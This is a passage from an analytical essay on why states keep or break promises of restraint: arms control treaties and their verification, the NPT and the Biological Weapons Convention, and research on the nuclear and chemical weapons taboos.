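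The Fund will also have less money than the treaty's experts wanted. They estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29, allAfrica reports. In November 2026 the members settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. At the same meeting they discussed why measured levels of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report. They encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have too few.

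## Keeping promises between enemies: arms control

The temptation to build while the other side holds back is much stronger with weapons than with refrigerants. Illegal CFC-11 did slow damage and monitoring stations could detect it, but a secret missile force might decide a war before anybody noticed it. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union faced this temptation most strongly, and their official doctrines condemned each other's whole way of life. They nevertheless signed binding limits on weapons they badly wanted, and mostly kept to them.

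In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her total includes terms that victors forced on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles, so the number of freely negotiated agreements is smaller.

### What the superpowers counted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced their first results in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two missile-defence sites each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, with land-based launchers held at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States gained a halt to a Soviet build-up that it was not trying to match, while the Soviet Union gained recognition as an equal and limits on missile defence, where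 the Americans had better technology.

Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that American policymakers have usually sought disarmament, a stable balance and military advantage from arms control talks all at once, and that the Nixon administration combined these aims in the ABM Treaty. So even people within one government could support the treaty for different reasons.

The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. A silo takes months to dig and cannot be moved. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the agreement left warheads out, and both countries went on adding them. Each country also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them.

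A second agreement, SALT II, followed in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both sides still broadly kept to its limits until the United States exceeded them in 1986, which suggests that reciprocity mattered more than legal duty.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of weapons. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, but the treaty also removed American missiles from West Germany that could have hit Soviet territory within minutes. Under START I, in 1991, the Soviet Union agreed to halve its number of heaviest missiles, the ones Washington feared most, in return for limits on American submarines and bombers. Russia's ageing forces were already shrinking when New START was signed in 2010, and the treaty held American forces to a similar number. In return, the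 United States regained the inspections that had ended with START I a few months earlier.

| Agreement | Main limits on each side | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen | Satellites |
| INF (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Lists of missiles and sites, inspections, permanent monitors outside one factory in each country |
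| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspections, exchange of data, including data from missile tests |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total | Data twice a year, notice of movements, up to 18 inspections a year |

The Signal's *Trump calls for new nuclear arms treaty as New START expires* (2026) sets out all three New START caps. To check the number of warheads, each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, with an identification number for each. Inspectors chose a base at short notice, and their hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors learned the number but not the design. Bombers were harder to count, so the negotiators agreed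 to treat each one as a single warhead, however many it could carry.

### Enough to catch a cheat, too little to help an attacker

The covers dealt with a problem that Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the main obstacle to limiting weapons. An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. People usually blame the fear of secret cheating instead. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could always remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but states refuse because of what else the inspectors would see.

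Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In any period, a secret programme succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the watcher notices the attempt with probability *d*. The attempt costs *c*. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under the punishment for cheating. *R* is what the two states together save by not racing or fighting, and the watcher can use it to reward restraint. Leaving aside the discount on future periods, the weapon-builder keeps its promise if

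[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)] × *R* ≥ *qG* − *c*.

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of 0.1 for *q*, 1 for *c*, 10 for *R* and 60 for *G*, the right side is 5. The promise then holds if the watcher would notice at least 44 per cent of failed attempts. With a more decisive weapon, where *G* is 80, the watcher would have to notice 67 per cent.

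Suppose satellites alone would catch 30 per cent. The state has to let inspectors in, but the more they see, the more the other state might gain by attacking or by building weapons to counter what they found. If monitoring above 60 per cent is too dangerous for the inspected state, the two states can limit the first weapon but not the second. In general, a deal is possible when the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating.

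Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, and neither side would have to trust the other. On this account, enemies need good inspection tools more than common values. But hostility still matters in the model because it affects how much the inspecting country would gain from what it learned. A government with no wish to attack would have little use for the layout of its neighbour's bases. A story that made two countries less hostile could therefore let them safely accept more inspection.

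### Battleships, palaces and silos

The arms treaties signed between the world wars fit the argument well. The naval powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship takes years to build and spies can see it in the dockyard. They never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, and British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies Britain had. One paper from 1933 described the risk of "disclosing the nakedness of the land" to France, which was relying on a British promise of help.

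Iraq is a less clear example. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because the places they wanted to see, including his palaces and the offices of his security service, held secrets his survival depended on. This explanation is convincing, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging coups. Their further claim, that without this danger Iraq would have opened up and avoided the 2003 war, is less convincing. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, entered presidential palaces and found no banned weapons, and the United States still invaded four months later.

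Coe and Vaynman also compare SALT I with a similar American proposal in 1964 to freeze missile numbers, which failed. They attribute the different outcomes to satellites. Satellites surely helped, but the balance of forces had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up.

The INF talks are better evidence, because the problem of inspection changed during them. These missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans asked to monitor a single missile factory,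 using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 separates the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon by then from its other members. The others promised never to acquire one and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they got access to nuclear technology for peaceful use, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

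The checks resemble an audit. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), who want to use the same method for particles that would cool the planet, describe it in *From Particles to Policy* as tracking material from production to use and investigating when the records don't match. Coe and Vaynman's argument helps explain why inspectors concentrate on material. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and often civilian, so inspectors can check them without learning many military secrets. Turning the material into a bomb takes less space and may happen on a military base.

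The NPT was a bargain between countries with the bomb and countries without it, and also between the two superpowers. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Soviet Union wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. The United States wanted to remain its allies' protector, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons work. Coe and Vaynman used the word "collusion" in the title of a 2015 article on the treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees Cold War arms control partly as a joint effort by the two powers to contain challenges to their dominance, challenges that both feared could lead to war between them.

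The treaty's members have long argued about which bargain matters more. Scheinman (2021) describes a dispute over whether disarmament by the nuclear powers affects other countries' willingness to go without the bomb. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first fifty years, even though the nuclear powers kept thousands of warheads. This suggests that disarmament was not the main condition for other members' restraint. Protection by an ally, fear of a neighbour's bomb and pressure from a superpower probably kept more members in than the promise of disarmament did.

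CSIS, a Washington research institute, also notes that no country has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. That record may reflect selection rather than the treaty's effect, because countries that wanted the bomb could stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. If 150 countries with no interest in a bomb all joined, along with only five of the ten that wanted one, about 3 per cent of members would be seeking a bomb, compared with all of the non-members, even if the treaty had changed nobody's behaviour.

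Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in a 2016 study. They estimated how willing each country was to make treaty commitments in general, and accounted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They suggest that the treaty discourages cheating by exposing it, and that it also works through politics inside member states. But a country's willingness to join treaties is different from its interest in the bomb, which researchers can't observe directly. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 quantitative studies reached varying results, and asks whether statistics can answer the question. Almost every country has joined, so few non-members are left for comparison. The treaty probably restrained some members, but nobody can say how many.

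The NPT's members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed document. The next one, scheduled for April and May 2026, fell within three months of the end of New START. The two largest nuclear powers then had no binding limits on their arsenals to cite as evidence that they were keeping their NPT promise to pursue disarmament.

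### Revulsion without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has much stronger moral language. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and its preamble calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". It does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

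The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the convention's official documents. Soon after signing, it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a large part of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which the authorities blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

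The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, largely because officials thought they added little to what nuclear weapons already provided. American compliance is therefore weak evidence that moral revulsion makes countries comply. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he had been sure the Americans were cheating too. If many of his colleagues thought the same, the convention's moral language had not convinced them that the United States was complying.

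Negotiators spent years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that the plan would not catch cheats and might expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. A laboratory making vaccines looks much like one making weapons, so inspectors would need to see almost everything, which makes this an especially severe case of Coe and Vaynman's dilemma.

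Most countries appear never to have built these weapons, which counts in the moral story's favour. But most had little use for them, and a government that did want them could break the convention for nearly twenty years.

### Scientists and "new thinking"

Ideas did travel between the superpowers. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed a manifesto asking people to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Two years later scientists from both blocs first met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences continued for decades, and many participants advised their governments.

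The ABM Treaty is the scientists' best claim to influence. American scientists argued that missile defences were dangerous, because a country that felt protected might strike first and its rival would build more missiles to get through. When President Johnson proposed limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea that defending one's own people could be wrong. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty. The political scientists Emanuel Adler and Matthew Evangelista both attribute some of the change to the scientists' contacts. But the United States had started building its own missile defence in the meantime, which gave Moscow a simpler reason to want limits. The scientists also spread mostly a theory of how an opponent would react, which people could accept without agreeing about communism.

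Mikhail Gorbachev's "new thinking", which lay behind his later treaty on conventional forces, had more moral content because it put some human interests above class struggle. It had already affected the missile talks. Gorbachev had refused to sign anything on INF missiles unless Reagan restricted his planned missile shield. Soviet scientists told him that they could defeat the shield cheaply, and in February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued publicly for separating the two issues. Gorbachev did so two weeks later. A leader with older ideas might have refused despite the same economic crisis and the same scientific advice, as his predecessors had refused intrusive inspections.

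Vaynman's explanation requires a smaller change of mind. If a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, negotiating seems pointless. If political changes on the other side lower that to about 50 per cent, a deal becomes worth the risk, as long as it includes strict inspections. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and they still hadn't settled the question when the two governments signed the treaty that December. Her evidence for the Soviet side is thinner. She infers that Moscow must have had similar doubts from advisers' memos on Reagan's troubles at home.

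The two explanations are compatible. Gorbachev's ideas changed what he wanted. The Americans did not have to share those ideas, only to suspect that he had changed, and they insisted on inspectors.

Both sides also believed that nuclear war would be unacceptable. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states accepted the unprecedented inspections of the NPT because they held this belief strongly. Reagan and Gorbachev expressed a similar belief in 1985 when they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

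### The sentence that outlived the treaties

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as its terms provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing the Russian missile and China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by its own moratorium on deploying missiles in that range.

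New START lasted longer. Russia stopped taking part in inspections in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during 2024 but committed no large-scale violation. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for a year beyond the treaty's expiry. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later Donald Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one, according to DW (2026).

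Trump wanted nuclear limits to cover China too. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) warned that making this a condition risked having no limits at all. The American position is understandable, though, because equality with Russia is worth less to Washington when it also has to deter a growing Chinese arsenal. China sees no reason to accept limits when it has far fewer weapons than the other two. Averre (2026), in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, describes three sets of goals that contradict one another.

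On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. The five official nuclear powers had also repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the three leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that there was no timetable, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The leaders' statement has stayed the same since 1985, while the treaties have disappeared as the balance of power and relations between the governments changed. The statement could hardly have preserved the treaties, because it does not specify how many missiles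 each country may build.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control between the United States and its rivals is impossible because the United States wants stability while they want to overturn the existing order. This is the necessity claim again, though American sceptics like him would rather build weapons than write a common philosophy. NIPP (2026), a research institute that shares his view, adds that Washington is reluctant to act when opponents cheat, and the five years between the INF accusation and the American withdrawal support that complaint. But the Soviet Union also wanted to change the existing order, and it still destroyed 1,846 missiles while American inspectors watched.

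In Shenzhen, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000. His answer was roughly that this would be hard for him to do.

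## Restraint in use: nuclear and chemical weapons

Arms control left the United States and Russia with thousands of nuclear warheads, yet no government has exploded one in war since August 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear that the victim or its allies would strike back in kind. This explains well why the superpowers didn't attack each other with nuclear weapons once both could retaliate, but not why nuclear states held back against countries without the bomb. The economist Schelling (2005) lists several cases of such restraint. In 1973 Israel did not use nuclear weapons on the Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal, although there were no civilians nearby. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union fought a long and disastrous war in Afghanistan without them.

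### The taboo in American records

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that leaders also held back because people had come to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable. She uses "taboo" to mean this belief, not the record of non-use that it helps explain. She claims that the overall pattern of restraint can't be explained without the taboo, but not that the taboo accounts for most of it.

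To test this, she compared the decision to bomb Japan with American decisions in three later wars, in which the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. If officials considered only military gains and risks, she would expect them not to talk about a taboo in private. If the taboo mattered, she would expect some of them to complain that it constrained them, or to reject nuclear use as simply wrong.

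In 1945 hardly any senior official thought the bomb needed special justification, but by the Korean War this had changed. When Chinese troops entered the war in late 1950, President Truman's top generals had practical reasons for not using atomic bombs: the stockpile was small, they saw few good targets, and an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official also warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Truman himself recoiled from using it again.

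Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, had more than a thousand atomic bombs and did not share Truman's scruples about using them. In private meetings in 1953, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the "tabu" on atomic weapons and discussed how to destroy it. Their complaints are excellent evidence that the taboo existed, since neither man had reason to invent a moral constraint he resented, but weaker evidence that it stopped them. That May, the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean peace talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

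Vietnam is a better test, because the United States lost. There were plenty of targets, including ports, bridges and airfields, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser for much of the war, recalled little fear of nuclear retaliation. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, both found nuclear weapons abhorrent. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, tried to interest State Department planners in nuclear devices that would have only conventional effects on the target, including one whose nuclear explosion would have taken place in the United States. The planners rejected them all, and Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off a nuclear explosive in anger, whatever its effects.

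President Nixon had fewer qualms about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff drew up a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam and separately studied nuclear strikes on its railway lines to China. He cancelled the attack after huge protests in October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have refrained from using small nuclear weapons if he could have done so secretly. Fear of a wider war with China was also a military reason for restraint, although officials disagreed about how likely such a war was.

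Before the 1991 Gulf War, President Bush privately decided against nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used chemical weapons. His chief of staff reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." But the American-led coalition could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that armies have good alternatives partly because the stigma against nuclear use led governments to develop them. That may be true over several decades, but that effect is hard to separate from the ordinary wish for more accurate bombs. She adds that the taboo made other weapons look acceptable by comparison, including the conventional bombs that wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems and led to many civilian deaths.

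### Reputation and convention

T. V. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word for the restraint on using nuclear weapons. A taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have detailed plans for using their weapons and have considered doing so in several crises. *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Paul, 2009) describes a tradition that nuclear states observe because they agree that nuclear use would be catastrophic for humanity, the environment and the user's reputation. A government that attacked a non-nuclear country with nuclear weapons would damage its relations with all other countries.

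In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) calls non-use a convention. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons that were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought these small weapons should be free of the stigma attached to larger ones, but the stigma applied to them too. The line between nuclear and non-nuclear held because everyone recognised it and expected others to do so. A limit on explosive power would have been much harder to keep, since a government that exceeded it slightly could always propose a new one. Tannenwald accepts that theorists who start from self-interest could easily explain such a convention. There is no good defence against nuclear weapons, so everyone gains from a rule against using them.

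An imaginary case helps separate the three explanations. Suppose a president could use one small nuclear weapon against a non-nuclear enemy and nobody would ever find out. Secrecy would protect both the country's reputation and the convention, so only a president who thought using the weapon was wrong would refuse. On Tannenwald's evidence, Truman, McNamara and Rusk might well have refused, while Nixon probably would not have. The records therefore support all three explanations, but for different people.

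### What the public says

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) used a survey experiment to test whether Americans share the nuclear taboo. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria, and chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike. Different groups read different estimates of each strike's chance of success. Only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 per cent chance, but about half did when the conventional strike's chance was 45 per cent. People who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that other states might later follow against America or its allies, which is closer to Schelling's convention than to a moral taboo.

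In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a harsher experiment, modelled on the choice Truman faced in 1945. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives of U.S. Military* describes a scenario in which the United States has invaded Iran and another 20,000 American soldiers would die taking Tehran. The alternative is to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad and deliberately killing civilians. The polling firm YouGov gave each group of respondents one version of the bombing.

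| Bombing offered instead of the invasion | Preferred the bombing |
|---|---|
| Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% |
| Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | 55.6% |
| Nuclear, 2 million civilians killed | just under half |

The first two rows differ only in the type of weapon, so the gap of about 11 points roughly measures how much respondents objected to nuclear weapons as such. Most respondents were still prepared to use one on a city.

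Americans express more restraint when the question doesn't mention saving American lives. In a survey by UMass Amherst, 83 per cent said that a nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal. War on the Rocks reports that the share of Americans who wished Truman had quickly dropped many more atomic bombs on Japan before it could surrender fell from 22.7 per cent in 1945 to 2.9 per cent in 2015. But people judging a decision made seventy years ago have nothing at stake, so the experiment on Iran is probably the better guide to how people would feel during a war.

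Americans are not unusual in their willingness to support nuclear use. *Kettles of hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) found that Israelis were the most willing and the British the least, with Americans and the French in between. Foreign disapproval may also be weaker than governments expect. Schwartz (2024) quotes an American strategy paper of 1950 which predicted that people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would be more likely than Americans to doubt the justice of a nuclear war. In his experiments in the United States and India, summarised in Lawfare, respondents were no less supportive of a nuclear strike by an ally or partner than of one by their own government. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported the strikes, even when a foreign country launched them. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons.

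The newest American work, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), supports the same conclusion. In its experiments with nearly 3,000 people, even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the expected number of American military deaths rose.

Researchers have also asked whether Russia's nuclear threats since 2022 have weakened the norm. *Hawks in the making* surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022 and found them more willing to use nuclear weapons after the invasion of Ukraine. Smetana and Onderco, in *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, found no such change among Russians asked about using them against NATO. In the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 71 per cent of Russians opposed a strike on a military target in Ukraine, and 64 per cent opposed even a demonstration explosion. The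 largest comparison so far is *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026), which repeated pre-war experiments with 13,200 people in five countries. The abstract for its June presentation describes the design but gives no results.

### What this says about leaders

Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use, as Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* reports. Their findings weaken one part of Tannenwald's argument, because voters who would support a nuclear strike are unlikely to prevent one. The findings don't show whether officials have their own moral objections. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found substantial differences between elites and the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public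 Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, attributes such gaps partly to the public knowing little about nuclear weapons and rarely thinking about them. If he is right, some survey respondents who approved of bombing Mashhad formed that opinion only when asked.

Officials do pay attention to public opinion, however. *Atomic Responsiveness*, by Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, varied how much public support a strike supposedly had. Herzog (2025), a co-author, says the participants were British parliamentarians and American and British government employees in policy roles. High public support made them notably more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a non-nuclear country, but had less effect when the strike was retaliation. Officials who overestimate the public's revulsion may therefore be more restrained than if they knew the survey results. Nixon, for example, seems to have acted on what he expected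 the public to do.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that theoretical problems limit what this body of research can tell us about non-use. One difficulty is that a respondent may reject a strike out of concern for morality, precedent or reputation, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which. No experiment has put someone in the position of a president consulting generals while a war goes badly.

### How gas became different

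Governments have repeatedly broken the rule against chemical weapons. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that the stigma was not inevitable. The stigma owes a good deal to an 1899 declaration in which states promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Nobody had such a weapon yet, so states seemed to give up little by promising. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, letting the wind carry the gas, and could claim that it had fired no projectiles.

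Gas caused only about one per cent of military deaths in the First World War, and survivors of shellfire often had worse injuries. Price thinks people came to regard it as uniquely terrible partly because poison had long been associated with treachery, and partly because lawyers and diplomats had already put it in a separate category. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but not its possession. Many states reserved the right to retaliate, so in practice the protocol was a promise not to use gas first.

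The promise not to use chemical weapons was also a standard for "civilised" countries, and Europeans did not always apply it to others. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s and killed several thousand Kurds with it at Halabja in 1988.

The military historian Bret Devereaux argued in a 2020 essay that modern armies avoid gas mainly because it is of little use to them. Modern soldiers have masks and suits, spread out and keep moving, so a tonne of high explosive usually does more damage to them than a tonne of gas. Gas still works against people who can't move or protect themselves. By this account, strong states banned a weapon that was mostly useful to weak ones.

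This argument is largely right but slightly overstated. Russia eventually declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. Armies don't usually keep that much of a weapon they consider useless, though these stockpiles were partly meant to deter the other side. Price would add that many officers never learned to use gas well because the stigma discouraged them from planning for it, much as Tannenwald says of atomic weapons in Korea.

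The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans possession as well as use. It has 193 members, which restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, as in the ozone treaty. The OPCW, an organisation in The Hague, inspects weapons sites and chemical factories. The United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile by July 2023.

### Syria and Ukraine

Syria's government used gas against people who could not retaliate with it. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and by some counts more than 1,400. President Obama had called chemical weapons a "red line", and Syria avoided American air strikes by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and giving up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It then kept attacking with chlorine, which has too many civilian uses to ban outright, and used sarin again in 2017.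 The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019. It attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government, and about 90 per cent came after Ghouta.

Chlorine was useful to the Syrian government because it is heavier than air and sinks into the basements where people shelter from bombs. A chlorine attack on Douma killed 43 people in April 2018, and within about a day the last rebels there agreed to leave. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical sites a week after the attack. Syria had given up most of its sarin under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its government was still willing to use chemical weapons.

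Russia's use of gas in Ukraine fits Devereaux's argument, because gas has become useful again on a front that hardly moves, while the stigma is the same as it was before the war. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, as well as tear gas, which the convention also bans as a method of warfare. Drones drop gas grenades into trenches, and soldiers who come out to breathe are exposed to ordinary weapons. Later that year the OPCW found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches but did not say who was responsible. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence said that Russian use was increasing. Russia denies all this.

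### Rules in the Second World War

Jeffrey Legro compared three rules from the Second World War in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997). He rated how strong each rule was before the war by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it, then looked at what happened during the war.

| Rule | Strength before the war | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines must get crews to safety before sinking merchant ships | Strong, with a clear text that dozens of states had accepted | Germany abandoned it within months, and the United States within hours of Pearl Harbor |
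| No first use of gas | Middling, since the United States and Japan had not ratified the protocol | Held between the European powers |
| No bombing of civilians | Weak, with no treaty in force | Partly held at first, then collapsed |

Legro found that military culture, meaning each service's beliefs about the right way to fight, predicted restraint better than the strength of a norm did. The submarine rule was the strongest norm but did not last the longest. German submariners had always expected to hunt merchant ships, while the Royal Navy was built around battleships and was slower to drop the rule. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland, and the German air force concentrated more on supporting the army. None of the European armies much liked gas, which was awkward to handle and slowed an advance.

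Three rules in one war are a small sample, and the cultures may have absorbed some of the norms. Winston Churchill's experience in 1944 shows how hard it is to separate the influence of culture from that of norms. He wanted to consider gas attacks on Germany and dismissed the moral objections as silly. His military chiefs advised against the attacks, partly because Germany would retaliate. He gave up, complaining that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

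*How Durable Is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo* draws on the history of bombing to argue that the norm against nuclear use is much more fragile than most analysts think. Many governments condemned the bombing of cities in 1939, but by 1945 several of them had burned cities to the ground.

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow rated how well each side followed the rules on subjects such as gas, prisoners and the treatment of civilians in wars between states from 1900 to 1991. One side's conduct closely followed the other's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Compliance was among the best on chemical weapons and worst on civilians. Morrow argues that this is because gas attacks usually need orders from the top, so the enemy knows whom to blame and how to respond. A soldier can kill a civilian without orders, and the enemy may be unable to tell whether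 the killing was policy.

Ratification helps this kind of reciprocity because it shows each side which rules the other intends to keep. This raises *p* in the assurance game. But as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, selection may explain part of the result.

### Where a taboo makes a difference

Governments have refrained from using gas mostly because they feared retaliation in kind or because gas wasn't useful enough. They used it against Ethiopians, Kurds and Syrian rebels because it worked and those groups couldn't respond with gas. The war with Japan is a partial exception. The United States didn't use gas there, although it would have suited the caves of Iwo Jima in early 1945 and Japan had little ability to gas Americans. President Roosevelt had publicly promised not to use gas first and apparently disliked it, but Germany was also still fighting and could have retaliated in Europe.

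Neither explanation accounts for Vietnam as easily, and the taboo probably did contribute to restraint there. The United States would have gained from nuclear strikes, but it could survive losing the war. Eisenhower came closer to using nuclear weapons when he saw no cheaper way to end the fighting in Korea, and the survey respondents became more willing to use them as American deaths rose. A taboo on a weapon seems to work best when a government can do without the advantage the weapon would give it.

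The taboo is also more likely to restrain a government that needs the goodwill of people who hold it. Nixon had to worry about voters and allies, whereas Syria's main ally, Russia, protected it with vetoes at the UN. Russia has needed China and India since 2022. In November of that year, when Western officials were seriously worried about a nuclear strike in Ukraine, Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons. He could do so without sharing NATO's view of the war. The G20, which includes Russia, declared both "inadmissible" the same month. Tannenwald likewise expects some states to observe the taboo out of conviction and others only because their partners care about it.

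The nuclear taboo may face its hardest test in South Asia. CNDP India's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan* summarises Tannenwald's view that the taboo is weak in Pakistan, partly because people there see nuclear weapons as the ultimate defence against India. India has promised not to use them first, but she thinks it has been drifting away from that promise.

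## Treaties built on a moral case: landmines and the nuclear ban

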